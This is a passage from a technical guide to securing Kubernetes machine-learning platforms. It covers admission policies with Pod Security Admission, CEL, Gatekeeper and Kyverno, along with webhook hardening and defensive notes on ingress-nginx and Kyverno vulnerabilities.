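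Signing keys, like the one the agents found in a readable Secret at Hugging Face, need stricter protection than tokens. Kubernetes recommends generating keys in specialised hardware, which can use a key without letting anyone copy it. Recent versions also let an external service sign service account tokens. If an application must read its key from a Secret, the administrator can move the Secret to a separate namespace, but this helps only if no other controller can read Secrets across the cluster.

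### Controllers that need broad permissions

Some controllers can still do great harm after their permissions are carefully reduced. For example, a storage driver needs close access to nodes, and an operator that follows a user's reference into another team's namespace may be using a permission it needs for its normal work.

Such misuse is also hard to detect from the RBAC rules. *JANUS* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in Kubernetes, notes that reading a sensitive Secret with an existing permission does not change the rules. An alert for new roles and bindings would miss that read, and an alert for every account with a dangerous permission would often be a false alarm.

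*KubeFence* (2025) tested whether minimal roles block malicious requests. The researchers recorded the requests of five operators running without any attacks and used audit2rbac to produce a minimal role for each operator. They then submitted malicious object definitions that exploited known flaws or unsafe settings. The minimal roles blocked none of them. The paper's proxy, also called KubeFence, checks the content of requests before they reach the API server, and it blocked them all.

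The roles failed because each operator needed to create those types of object, and the unsafe settings, such as sharing the node's network, were in the objects' content. The test did not cover the attacks that minimal roles stop well, such as running commands in other teams' pods. A cluster needs minimal roles to stop those attacks and a check on each object's content to stop the others.

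## Writing admission rules with built-in policies, Gatekeeper and Kyverno

An admission rule can check every field of an object before the API server stores it. RBAC controls whether Ines may create training jobs in `vision`, and an admission rule can, for example, limit her to jobs that use the platform team's images or request at most eight GPUs. An admission rule can also forbid something outright, which RBAC cannot. Admission rules apply even to members of `system:masters`, who bypass RBAC, although they can usually delete the rule first.

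The API server does not run admission rules on plain reads, so they cannot stop a controller from reading another team's Secret. They also do not affect existing objects, so if an administrator forbids privileged pods today, one that started yesterday keeps running.

Kubernetes has two built-in tools for checking the content of requests: Pod Security Admission and admission policies written in the CEL language. OPA Gatekeeper and Kyverno are policy engines that an administrator installs separately.

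### Pod Security Admission and its three levels

Administrators don't have to write rules to use Pod Security Admission, which has been stable since Kubernetes 1.25. They choose one of three fixed levels for each namespace, and Kubernetes checks each new pod against that level. Two of the levels restrict *capabilities*, the separate powers that make up the root user's authority in Linux, such as changing network settings or a file's owner.

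| Level | What it refuses | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| `privileged` | Nothing | Storage drivers, GPU drivers and other system components |
| `baseline` | Privileged containers, use of the node's network, processes or files, and added capabilities outside a list of 13 | Most notebooks and training jobs |
| `restricted` | Also containers that run as root, can gain privileges after starting, or do not drop all capabilities (they may add back one, for low-numbered ports) | Model servers and anything less trusted |

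The administrator sets the level with labels on the namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: vision-training
  labels:
    purpose: training
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: baseline
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce-version: v1.36
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn: restricted
```

Here the API server refuses pods that break `baseline` and warns about those that break only `restricted`. The version label keeps an upgrade from tightening the level unexpectedly. For example, version 1.34 added a check on the addresses that a pod's health probes may contact.

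The `warn` mode and the `audit` mode, which writes to the audit log, also check built-in workload objects such as Jobs. The `enforce` mode checks only pods, so the API server accepts a Job that specifies privileged pods, then rejects the pods.

Every pod in a namespace gets the same level, and there is no level between `privileged` and `baseline`. According to the Kubernetes documentation, applications that need more privileges than `baseline` allows differ too much in their needs to share a standard level. An administrator can exempt a username, a namespace or a *runtime class*, which selects the software that runs a pod's containers. Exempting a runtime class exempts every pod that names it, so this makes sense only for classes that isolate pods well, such as one that runs each pod in a virtual machine.

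Pod Security Admission does not check service accounts, images or custom resources. Those need a rule that somebody writes.

### Built-in policies in CEL

A `ValidatingAdmissionPolicy` contains conditions written in CEL (Common Expression Language), a small language for true-or-false expressions. A request fails the policy if any condition is false. The policy has no effect without a second object, the binding, which determines where it applies and whether a failure leads to a refusal, a warning or an audit log entry.

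The API server evaluates the expressions itself, which avoids the delay of calling a webhook and the work of keeping one running. These policies have been stable since Kubernetes 1.30. They accept or reject an object without changing it, as Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy v1* specifies. A separate `MutatingAdmissionPolicy` can change objects, for instance by adding a label or a missing security setting. It became stable in version 1.36, according to the software company MetalBear.

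A CEL policy can read the object, its previous version, the requester's name and groups, the namespace's labels, and a settings object that the administrator supplies. It can't look up arbitrary other objects, so it could not check whether a team already has five jobs running. It can, however, ask whether the requester holds a particular permission. This gives administrators a way to prevent the confused-deputy problem without writing a webhook. For the model-serving operator whose objects can name a Secret in another namespace, the rule would be:

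```yaml
# Part of a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
validations:
- expression: >-
    authorizer.group("").resource("secrets")
    .namespace(object.spec.secretRef.namespace)
    .name(object.spec.secretRef.name)
    .check("get").allowed()
  message: "You may not read the Secret that this object names."
```

The rule makes the same check as the `SubjectAccessReview` webhook described earlier, and it has the same weakness when another controller creates the object on the user's behalf.

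Built-in policies do not report on objects that already exist. Kubernetes 1.37 can load these policies from files on the API server's disk. According to Kubernetes (2026), this beta feature keeps them in force from startup.

### OPA Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper runs as pods in the cluster, and the API server calls it as an admission webhook. It is based on Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose program that evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. Each rule has two parts. A *constraint template* contains the logic and defines a new type of object for the rule's settings. A *constraint* is an object of that type, which specifies the objects to check and fills in the settings. In an example from Kubernetes (2019), one constraint requires the label `hr` on every namespace, and a second could use the same template to require `finance`. On a platform team, one person who knows Rego can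 write the templates, and everyone else can add constraints.

Gatekeeper's *audit* periodically checks existing objects against the constraints and records violations in each constraint's status. It would find a privileged pod that started before the rule existed but would not stop it.

Templates can also use CEL. According to Gatekeeper's *Integration with Kubernetes Validating Admission Policy*, Gatekeeper can turn a CEL template into a built-in policy, which the API server enforces with Gatekeeper's webhook as a backup. Gatekeeper introduced this as an alpha feature in version 3.16. Since version 3.22.0, the generated policies have by default had the same scope as Gatekeeper itself, according to the release notes in Big Bang's *chore(deps): update gatekeeper*. Rules that depend on other objects or outside data still need Rego and the webhook.

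Gatekeeper can change objects as well as reject them, a feature that became stable in version 3.10, according to release notes copied by NewReleases. The latest version listed on the *gatekeeper* page of Big Bang, a US Defense Department software platform, is 3.23.1.

### Kyverno

Kyverno also runs as a webhook. The company Nirmata created it and donated it in 2020 to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, where it is now a graduated project, according to CNCF's *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (2026). It originally used patterns written in YAML, the format of Kubernetes objects, and has since moved to CEL. It has a separate type of policy for each task:

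| Type | What it does | Example on a machine-learning platform |
|---|---|---|
| `ValidatingPolicy` | Accepts or refuses an object | Refuse jobs with an unapproved service account |
| `MutatingPolicy` | Changes new or existing objects | Turn off automatic token mounting for model servers |
| `GeneratingPolicy` | Creates or copies other objects | Add a default network policy to each new namespace |
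| `ImageValidatingPolicy` | Checks image signatures and signed statements about how an image was built | Refuse model servers that the build system did not sign |
| `DeletingPolicy` | Deletes matching objects on a schedule | Remove notebooks that have passed an agreed age |

The first four cover Kyverno's traditional functions of validation, mutation, generation and image verification. A `PolicyException` exempts chosen objects from a rule without changing the policy. Anyone who can create one can switch off a control, so only the platform team should have that permission. Kyverno also scans existing objects and writes the results to standard report objects that other tools can read.

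Kyverno (2026) planned to remove `ClusterPolicy`, its older, widely used policy type, in version 1.20, expected in November 2026. Version 1.19, released in August, was the last to support it fully. An administrator who upgrades without converting those rules would lose their protection. Nirmata's *Kyverno Policy* (2026) reports that `ClusterPolicy` had received only critical fixes since version 1.17, when Kyverno (2026) declared the new types ready for production. Many examples on the web still use the old type. Upgrades are also hard to postpone, because with version 1.18 Kyverno (2026) advised users to plan around a three-month support window.

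### Choosing between the tools

| | Pod Security Admission | Built-in CEL policies | Gatekeeper | Kyverno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | None, only three levels | CEL | Rego or CEL | CEL |
| Can consult other objects | Only the namespace's labels | The namespace, a settings object and the requester's permissions | Yes, with Rego | Yes |
| Can change requests | No | Yes, through a separate policy type | Yes | Yes, and can create other objects |
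| Reports on existing objects | No regular reports | No | Yes, through audit | Yes, through background scans |
| Depends on a separate service | No | No | Yes, except for rules it hands to the API server | Yes |
| Release and maturity | Stable since Kubernetes 1.25 | Stable since 1.30, or 1.36 for changing requests | 3.23.1 | 1.19, with 1.20 expected in November 2026 |

Kubernetes 1.37 was still the current version on 23 November 2026, when Kubernetes (2026) previewed version 1.38.

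Pod Security Admission belongs on every cluster because it adds almost no overhead and stops the most dangerous pods. Built-in policies are the best choice for rules that depend only on the object and its requester. They keep working when a policy engine is down, and a small team has one less privileged service to maintain.

A policy engine is worth the extra work when an organisation needs to know which existing objects break its rules, or when a rule depends on other objects. Kyverno's comparison with built-in policies also lists exceptions and testing tools as advantages of Kyverno. Built-in policies can also exclude certain objects through conditions, but the administrator has to edit the policy or its binding for each exception, which becomes tedious with thirty research groups.

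Kyverno is better than Gatekeeper for checking image signatures, creating objects in new namespaces and handling many exceptions. Gatekeeper suits organisations that already use Rego for other systems, or that want many variations of a few well-tested templates. Running both would double the maintenance and leave users unsure which engine had rejected their job.

### A rule for training jobs

Suppose Ines's team submits its training jobs in the `vision-training` namespace defined above and keeps its notebooks elsewhere. The platform team wants jobs in `vision-training` to use only the `training-runner` service account and never request privileged pods.

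The example uses `PyTorchJob`, a type from Kubeflow's older training operator, because it contains a complete pod template for each kind of worker. Both conditions can therefore apply to the job as well as to its pods.

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: training-pods
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
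    - apiGroups: ["kubeflow.org"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      resources: ["pytorchjobs"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      resources: ["pods"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      resources: ["pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
  variables:
  - name: approved
    expression: '["training-runner"]'
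  - name: podSpecs
    expression: >-
      object.kind == "Pod"
      ? [object.spec]
      : object.spec.pytorchReplicaSpecs.map(r,
        object.spec.pytorchReplicaSpecs[r].template.spec)
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.podSpecs.all(s,
      s.?serviceAccountName.orValue("default")
      in variables.approved)
    message: "Use the service account training-runner."
  - expression: >-
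      variables.podSpecs.all(s,
      (s.containers
      + s.?initContainers.orValue([])
      + s.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([]))
      .all(c, !c.?securityContext.?privileged.orValue(false)))
    message: "Training pods may not be privileged."
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: training-pods
spec:
  policyName: training-pods
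  validationActions: ["Deny"]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        purpose: training
```

The variable `podSpecs` holds the pod's settings if the object is a pod, and every template in the job if it is a `PyTorchJob`. Both conditions check this list. If a template names no service account, the rule assumes `default`, which Kubernetes would assign, and refuses the object. The second condition covers a pod's main containers, the init containers that run before them, and *ephemeral* containers, which somebody can add to a running pod for debugging. With `failurePolicy: Fail`, the API server also refuses an object if an expression causes an error.

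The rule checks a pod at creation and whenever someone adds an ephemeral container. It skips other updates because they cannot change a pod's service account or make an existing container privileged. Checking those updates could also block routine clean-up of pods that predate the rule.

Even if privileged containers are forbidden, a pod that mounts the node's files can do much of the same damage. The `baseline` level on the namespace covers those mounts and the other host settings. The second condition overlaps with `baseline` for pods but also applies to the job, which Pod Security Admission does not check.

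**The same rule in Gatekeeper.** The logic goes into a template, and the list of approved accounts goes into a constraint. This version uses Rego:

```yaml
apiVersion: templates.gatekeeper.sh/v1
kind: ConstraintTemplate
metadata:
  name: trainingpods
spec:
  crd:
    spec:
      names:
        kind: TrainingPods
      validation:
        openAPIV3Schema:
          type: object
          properties:
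            approved:
              type: array
              items:
                type: string
  targets:
  - target: admission.k8s.gatekeeper.sh
    rego: |
      package trainingpods

      pod_specs[s] {
        input.review.kind.kind == "Pod"
        s := input.review.object.spec
      }
      pod_specs[s] {
        input.review.kind.kind == "PyTorchJob"
        s := input.review.object.spec.pytorchReplicaSpecs[_].template.spec
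      }

      approved(account) {
        input.parameters.approved[_] == account
      }

      violation[{"msg": "Use an approved service account."}] {
        pod_specs[s]
        account := object.get(s, "serviceAccountName", "default")
        not approved(account)
      }
      violation[{"msg": "Training pods may not be privileged."}] {
        pod_specs[s]
        groups := ["containers", "initContainers", "ephemeralContainers"]
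        s[groups[_]][_].securityContext.privileged
      }
---
apiVersion: constraints.gatekeeper.sh/v1beta1
kind: TrainingPods
metadata:
  name: training-pods
spec:
  match:
    kinds:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      kinds: ["Pod"]
    - apiGroups: ["kubeflow.org"]
      kinds: ["PyTorchJob"]
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        purpose: training
  parameters:
    approved: ["training-runner"]
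```

The conditions in a Rego rule are the reverse of those in a CEL expression, because Rego describes a violation and CEL describes an acceptable object. The administrator can approve different accounts for another group of namespaces by adding a second constraint. Gatekeeper's audit will also list existing jobs and pods that break the rule. As written, this version also checks updates to pods, so jobs already running should finish before it takes effect.

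*Validating Workload Resources using ExpansionTemplate* describes another way for Gatekeeper to check jobs. An `ExpansionTemplate` specifies where to find an object's pod template. Gatekeeper builds a temporary pod from that template, applies the pod rules to it and refuses the parent object if the pod would break one. This saves writing every rule twice. The feature is in beta, is on by default and works best for types with a single template in a fixed place. A `PyTorchJob` has several templates, so the explicit rule above is easier to get right.

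**The same rule in Kyverno.** The CEL stays the same. Kyverno combines the policy and binding in one object and can scan existing objects in the background:

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: training-pods
spec:
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
  evaluation:
    background:
      enabled: true
  matchConstraints:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
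        purpose: training
    # resourceRules as in the built-in policy
  # variables and validations as in the built-in policy
```

Kyverno can automatically extend a pod rule to Deployments, Jobs and other built-in workload types. Kyverno's *Auto-Gen Rules* notes that third-party custom resources may also contain pod templates, but it does not list `PyTorchJob` among the built-in types. The administrator therefore has to keep the explicit check on `PyTorchJob`.

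### Why both the job and its pods need checking

When Ines submits a `PyTorchJob`, the API server evaluates the rule with her as the requester. The training operator then requests the job's pods under its own identity, so a rule evaluated at that point can't distinguish settings Ines chose from those a colleague chose.

Checking only the pods would keep a forbidden pod from starting, but Ines's command would still succeed. Her job would never run, and she would have to search the cluster's events for the reason. The operator might also keep trying to create the pods. A check on the job gives her the reason at once. It can also catch settings that never reach a pod, such as a reference to another team's Secret, or a custom resource that makes its controller create a ClusterRoleBinding.

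Checking only the job leaves larger gaps, because the job does not always contain the pod's final settings. Pods still accept an old field, `serviceAccount`, which Kubernetes copies into `serviceAccountName` when the newer field is empty. The rule above checks only the newer field, so it can give the wrong result for a job that uses the old one. If `default` were on the approved list, such a job would pass with any account. The pod check would still reject pods with an unapproved account, because Kubernetes would have filled in `serviceAccountName` by then. Webhooks may also add containers to a pod after the operator requests the pod.

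A `TrainJob` takes most of its pod settings from its runtime. If users may create runtimes in their own namespace, a rule that checks only the `TrainJob` will miss the settings in those runtimes. Rules for a `TrainJob`'s own overrides also need checking at upgrades, because Kubeflow has changed the interface for them. If a rule accepts a missing field and that field is renamed, the rule will stop checking anything, and the API server won't report an error.

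Pods can also arrive by a route the administrator forgot, such as the V1 route in Red Hat's pipelines server, which skipped the newer compiler's security settings. Every route ends in a request to create a pod, so the admission check on pods should be the one the cluster relies on for security. For the same reason, the training operator's service account should not be exempt from it.

### Exceptions that machine-learning workloads need

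Most training jobs need much less than privileged access, but administrators often relax the rules for a whole namespace because these jobs have a reputation for needing it.

| Need | Setting that people often use | Does `baseline` allow it? | Narrower way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | A privileged container, or a mount of the node's device files | No | Request the GPU as a resource |
| Fast connections between nodes | The node's own network, and often the `IPC_LOCK` capability | No | A second network interface for the pod, and only the capability it needs |
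| Shared memory | The node's shared memory (`hostIPC`) | No | A temporary volume held in memory |

A pod can request GPUs the way it requests memory, for example with `nvidia.com/gpu: 2`. Software on the node then makes the GPUs available inside the container. The container doesn't need privileged mode, and this works even under `restricted`. Since Kubernetes 1.37, drivers for the newer Dynamic Resource Allocation system can handle such requests without a separate device plugin, and Kubernetes lists this as stable.

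The software that installs GPU drivers and registers devices needs privileged access. It should run in its own namespace, which ordinary users can't write to and the administrator exempts from the rule against privileged containers. An example in Kubernetes (2026) exempts Kubernetes' own components in the same way, by applying the rule to every namespace except `kube-system`.

Large training jobs constantly exchange data between nodes, so many clusters use RDMA, which lets a network card read and write another machine's memory directly. To set up RDMA, some installation guides put pods on the node's own network. A pod on that network can listen on the node's addresses, and network policies often do not apply to it. It may also reach the metadata service, where the agents at Hugging Face got their first node credentials.

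A better arrangement gives the pod a second network interface for training traffic and leaves its ordinary interface under the usual controls. Dynamic Resource Allocation now makes this easier because drivers have a standard way to report the address of the interface they assigned. Clusters without suitable network cards and drivers will still have to use the node's network.

RDMA programs also commonly need `IPC_LOCK`, which lets them lock memory in place, but the `baseline` level does not permit adding it. No level allows just one extra capability, so the administrator has to set the namespace to `privileged` and restore the other `baseline` restrictions with a CEL policy or a policy engine. If the administrator forgets a restriction, every user of the namespace can do what it would have blocked, so these jobs should run in their own namespace with as few users as possible.

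**Shared memory.** PyTorch's data-loading processes pass batches to one another through shared memory, and the small default in many containers makes them crash. Sharing the node's memory area solves the problem but exposes the data to other programs there. A volume held in memory solves it too, and all three levels allow one:

```yaml
# Part of a pod template
containers:
- name: trainer
  image: registry.example.org/trainer:2.3
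  volumeMounts:
  - name: shared-memory
    mountPath: /dev/shm
volumes:
- name: shared-memory
  emptyDir:
    medium: Memory
    sizeLimit: 16Gi
```

The volume counts towards the container's memory limit, so the limit has to be large enough for both.

### How defaults reduce the effect of a flaw

Strict settings also help against flaws that the rule writers didn't know about. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-57852* describes one in the container images for ModelMesh, a part of KServe that serves many models from shared pods. The build left `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a container's users, writable by the root group. An attacker who could already run commands in the container as a member of that group could add a user with root's ID number and become root inside the container.

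Switching to that user requires the `SETUID` and `SETGID` capabilities. OpenShift's default constraint for these containers, `restricted-v2`, removes both. Red Hat therefore rated the flaw Low instead of Moderate in OpenShift AI, although its CVSS score stayed at 6.4.

The lower rating does not apply to every cluster that runs the same image. On ordinary Kubernetes, the `restricted` level offers similar protection because it makes containers drop all capabilities. The `baseline` level does not, because it permits `SETUID` and `SETGID`. An administrator who runs ModelMesh under `baseline` should use the Moderate rating and update the images promptly. An attacker who becomes root in a container does not yet control the node, but can more easily exploit flaws in the kernel or the container software.

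Few projects remove capabilities voluntarily. *KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 open-source projects that define Kubernetes containers. Of these, 112 (74.67%) did not configure capabilities and so kept whatever the container software grants by default. Only 19.33% dropped all capabilities in at least one file. About four in five would therefore fail the `restricted` level as published, which helps explain why administrators settle for `baseline`.

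The study's tool, also called KubeCap, works out which capabilities a program needs. It finds the program that a container starts and traces which requests that program's code can make to the Linux kernel. A language model uses the kernel's source code to produce rules about which requests need which capabilities, and KubeCap uses these rules to write a corrected configuration. On ten Go projects, it removed 54.97% of capabilities on average. One container ran in privileged mode with all 41 capabilities, and the tool classified 35 of them as unnecessary.

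Liu and colleagues tested the corrected configurations of three projects, and all three still worked. In one, Amazon's network plugin for Kubernetes, the tool removed the capability to send raw network packets but kept the one for changing network settings, without which the plugin failed. The average gives every capability equal weight, but a single broad one such as `SYS_ADMIN` can be more dangerous than ten minor ones, so the average is a poor measure of how much risk the tool removed.

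KubeCap could help with the controllers of a machine-learning platform, many of which are Go programs. It can't analyse a training job, which usually runs Python code that may change with every submission. For training jobs, it is more practical to drop every capability by default and add one back when a job demonstrably needs it. A `MutatingAdmissionPolicy` or Kyverno's `MutatingPolicy` can add this setting to containers that omit it, so researchers don't have to edit their jobs. Notebook images that install system packages as root are likely to fail under this default. Building the packages into the image beforehand avoids this and lets the notebook run as an ordinary user.

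## Protecting the admission webhooks and the policy engine

An admission rule protects a cluster only while the API server evaluates it. For rules in Gatekeeper or Kyverno, evaluation depends on a network call to a pod in the same cluster. The protection ends, sometimes without an error, if the pod stops responding, if someone changes the configuration that makes the API server call it, or if the engine has a flaw.

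| What goes wrong | What happens to requests | How an administrator can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The webhook doesn't answer and is set to `Ignore` | The API server admits them unchecked | The metric `apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count` rises |
| The webhook doesn't answer and is set to `Fail` | The API server refuses them | Users get errors and new pods don't start |
| An exclusion covers too much | The API server never calls the webhook | A review of the configuration, or a scan of existing objects |
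| Someone deletes the webhook's configuration | The API server never calls the webhook | An audit log entry, and a drop in refusals |
| The engine skips a rule by mistake | The engine approves them | A scan of existing objects, if the same flaw doesn't affect it |

The metric in the first row comes from Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, a design document that lists it as the sign of an unreachable webhook. Any increase should trigger an alert, because each one means a request went through unchecked.

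### The settings of a webhook

Gatekeeper and Kyverno create their own webhook configurations, so many administrators have never read theirs. A simple one looks like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingWebhookConfiguration
metadata:
  name: workload-rules
webhooks:
- name: workload-rules.example.org
  admissionReviewVersions: ["v1"]
  sideEffects: None
  failurePolicy: Fail
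  timeoutSeconds: 3
  rules:
  - apiGroups: [""]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    resources: ["pods"]
    operations: ["CREATE"]
  - apiGroups: [""]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    resources: ["pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
    operations: ["UPDATE"]
  namespaceSelector:
    matchExpressions:
    - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
      operator: NotIn
      values: ["kube-system", "policy-engine"]
  clientConfig:
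    service:
      namespace: policy-engine
      name: policy-engine
      path: /validate
    caBundle: "<base64-encoded certificate>"
```

The API server calls the webhook only for the types and operations listed under `rules`. By default, this includes requests that use another API version of the same type, so a user can't avoid the check by choosing an older version. Setting `matchPolicy` to `Exact` removes that protection.

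A webhook that matches too many requests can also break a cluster. If it intercepts the requests Kubernetes uses to check tokens and permissions, a webhook outage can lock administrators out. Since version 1.37, the API server doesn't call webhooks for these requests by default, according to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*.

**Excluded namespaces.** The example excludes `policy-engine`, where the webhook runs. Without that exclusion, an outage could become permanent, because the API server would have to call the webhook before creating a replacement webhook pod, and with `Fail` it would reject the pod when the call failed. The Kubernetes documentation warns of similar loops when two webhooks check each other's pods, or when a webhook checks the network plugin it depends on.

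Forbidden pods can run in an excluded namespace, so only the platform team should be able to create pods there. The namespace selector matches labels, not names, as the hosting company SysEleven points out, so a selector that looks for a label called `name` would not exclude `kube-system`. The label `kubernetes.io/metadata.name` is safe to use because the API server sets it. If the exclusion relied on a label such as `skip-checks`, anyone who could edit a namespace could exempt it. Selecting by object labels is riskier still, because users write those labels themselves.

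The API server waits 10 seconds for a webhook to answer by default, according to Kubernetes, and then treats the call as failed. It calls validating webhooks in parallel but mutating webhooks one after another, so three unresponsive mutating webhooks would delay each request by 30 seconds at the default timeout, or by 6 seconds with a 2-second timeout. SysEleven recommends a shorter timeout with `Ignore`. Otherwise the client may give up before the API server admits the request. But if the timeout is too short, the API server will treat slow answers during an ordinary busy period as failures.

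**Failure policy.** `Ignore` admits a request when the call fails, and `Fail`, the default, refuses it.

### What a ten-minute outage costs

If a cluster creates 40 pods a minute and its policy engine is unreachable for 10 minutes, the webhook's `failurePolicy` determines what happens to those 400 pods. They start without the engine's checks if it is set to `Ignore`, but the API server rejects them all if it is set to `Fail`.

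If one in a hundred of the 400 pods would have broken a rule, `Ignore` admits four forbidden pods, which keep running after the engine recovers until someone finds and removes them. With `Fail`, most of the 400 pods are only delayed, because controllers retry, but users will notice the delay if any of them replace crashed model servers.

These averages hold only if outages are accidental. An attacker who can cause an outage can choose when it happens and needs to get only one pod admitted during it. Causing one may not be hard. OSV's *CVE-2026-24514* (2026) describes a flaw in ingress-nginx, which routes outside traffic into clusters. An attacker could make its admission webhook consume excessive memory by sending it large requests. If a policy engine had a similar flaw and was set to `Ignore`, the attacker could switch off its rules.

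Rules that protect the cluster should set `failurePolicy` to `Fail`. For mutating webhooks, Kubernetes recommends `Ignore`, combined with a validating rule that checks the final object. If a webhook that adds a security setting is down, pods that already have the setting still start, and the validating rule rejects pods that lack it.

An administrator can make `Fail` less disruptive by narrowing what the webhook matches. If researchers' namespaces account for 30 of the 40 pods a minute and the webhook checks only those namespaces, the outage blocks 300 pods and the other 100 start normally. Repeating the most important rules in Pod Security Admission or a built-in policy also helps, because neither depends on the engine. Even with `Ignore`, those rules would still have applied to all 400 pods.

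A new webhook can start in a single test namespace with its failure policy set to `Ignore`. Once it has run there without refusing legitimate requests, the administrator can extend it to other namespaces and change the policy to `Fail`.

### Keeping the webhook available

Several copies of the engine protect against the failure of one pod, but only if they don't all run on the same machine. Cisco's Outshift advises spreading them across nodes and zones and setting a *pod disruption budget*, which limits how many copies planned maintenance can stop at once. For an engine with three copies, it could be:

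```yaml
apiVersion: policy/v1
kind: PodDisruptionBudget
metadata:
  name: policy-engine
  namespace: policy-engine
spec:
  minAvailable: 2
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: policy-engine
```

With only two copies, the same budget would stop administrators from draining either copy's node for an upgrade. The budget also doesn't protect against node crashes.

Extra copies don't help when a certificate expires, because all copies usually share one certificate and become unusable at the same moment. The API server calls webhooks over an encrypted connection and checks that the certificate matches the service's name, `policy-engine.policy-engine.svc` in the example above. Policy engines normally renew their certificates automatically, but an alert a few weeks before expiry catches failed renewals.

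### Who can switch the rules off

Anyone who can delete a webhook's configuration can disable the webhook, and anyone who can edit the configuration can add an exclusion. An attacker who can create a configuration can point a new webhook to a server of their choice, and the API server will then send that server every object the webhook matches, including new Secrets. A mutating webhook can also rewrite those objects.

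Kubernetes advises limiting these permissions to trusted people and programs, and restricting who can create or change anything in the webhook server's namespace. The same care should apply to the built-in policies and their bindings. These commands test whether Ines could weaken the rules:

```sh
kubectl auth can-i update validatingwebhookconfigurations --as ines
kubectl auth can-i delete validatingadmissionpolicybindings --as ines
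kubectl auth can-i update namespaces --as ines
kubectl auth can-i create policyexceptions.policies.kyverno.io \
  --namespace vision --as ines
```

The third command matters because many rules, including the one for training jobs in the previous section, apply only to namespaces with a certain label. Anyone who can change that label can exempt the namespace from the rule.

The last command covers Kyverno's policy exceptions. An administrator who still uses the older policy types should repeat it for the group `kyverno.io`. OSV's *GHSA-qjvc-p88j-j9rm* (2024) reports that Kyverno accepted exceptions from any namespace by default. Kyverno can restrict them to a single namespace, which the platform team can control.

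### The ingress-nginx flaws of 2025

An admission webhook is also a server that processes other people's input, and it often has extensive permissions. In March 2025, the Kubernetes project fixed five flaws in ingress-nginx, and the worst was in its admission webhook.

An `Ingress` object describes how traffic from outside the cluster should reach an application. The ingress-nginx controller turns these objects into settings for the nginx web server, and its validating webhook warns users about mistakes before the API server stores the object. According to Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025), four of the flaws let a specially written `Ingress` make nginx misbehave, for example by revealing Secrets. By default, the controller could read every Secret in the cluster, so a user who could create an `Ingress` could often take over the cluster.

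The fifth flaw, CVE-2025-1974 (CVSS 9.8), removed the need for that permission. It let anything on the pod network exploit the configuration flaws through the webhook without credentials. A compromised model server would have had a good chance of taking over the cluster, even if its service account had no permissions.

Versions 1.11.5 and 1.12.1 fixed all five flaws, according to the official advisory (Sable, in *[Security Advisory] Multiple vulnerabilities in ingress-nginx*). The Hacker News (2025) also lists 1.10.7, on the older release line, as fixed. Administrators who could not upgrade could turn off the webhook to block the route that needed no credentials, but users with permission to create an `Ingress` could still exploit the other four flaws.

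In *IngressNightmare*, the security firm Wiz, which discovered the flaws, estimated that about 43% of cloud environments were vulnerable. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Wiz also found more than 6,500 clusters with vulnerable admission controllers reachable from the public internet. Wiz had seen no attacks at the time. Admission webhooks don't need to be reachable from the internet, because only the API server should call them.

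Both Wiz and The Hacker News recommended letting only the API server connect to admission controllers. Such a network rule would have protected an unpatched cluster against attacks from other pods. The rule can be hard to write because the API server usually runs outside the pod network and has to be identified by address. On a managed service, its calls may come from addresses that the customer doesn't control or that ordinary nodes share. A webhook can instead require the API server to authenticate with a token or certificate, but setting this up requires access to the API server's configuration, which customers of managed services rarely have.

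Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026) announced that the ingress-nginx project would end in March 2026, with no security fixes afterwards, although about half of cloud native environments relied on it. Filtering the webhook's traffic won't fix flaws found later, so administrators who still run ingress-nginx should move to the Gateway API or another ingress controller.

### Flaws in Kyverno and Gatekeeper

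A policy engine is a controller that reads objects other people write. Kyverno's admission controller typically has cluster-wide permissions, and teams can create some types of Kyverno policy in their own namespaces. This combination makes Kyverno a possible confused deputy, and researchers found several flaws of that kind in 2026.

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | What they could do | Versions with the fix |
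|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22039 | Author of a `Policy` in one namespace | Send requests to the API server as Kyverno | 1.15.3, 1.16.3 |
| CVE-2026-41068 | Author of a `Policy` in one namespace | Read ConfigMaps in any namespace | 1.17.2 |
| CVE-2026-54523 | Author of a `NamespacedMutatingPolicy` | Create objects in any namespace | 1.18.2 |

Kyverno policies can query the API server while they evaluate an object. In CVE-2026-22039, which scored 9.9, Kyverno made these requests under its own service account without checking that they stayed within the policy's namespace. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22039* (2026), an attacker could read other teams' data and create cluster-wide policies, within the limits of Kyverno's own role. Nirmata's *Kyverno Security Advisory* (2026) states that the vulnerabilities disclosed in January affected all versions of Kyverno, and reports no evidence of attacks.

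The fix validated the address of each lookup but did not cover a related feature that reads ConfigMaps. That feature accepted any namespace, as OSV's *CVE-2026-41068* explains, and needed a separate fix.

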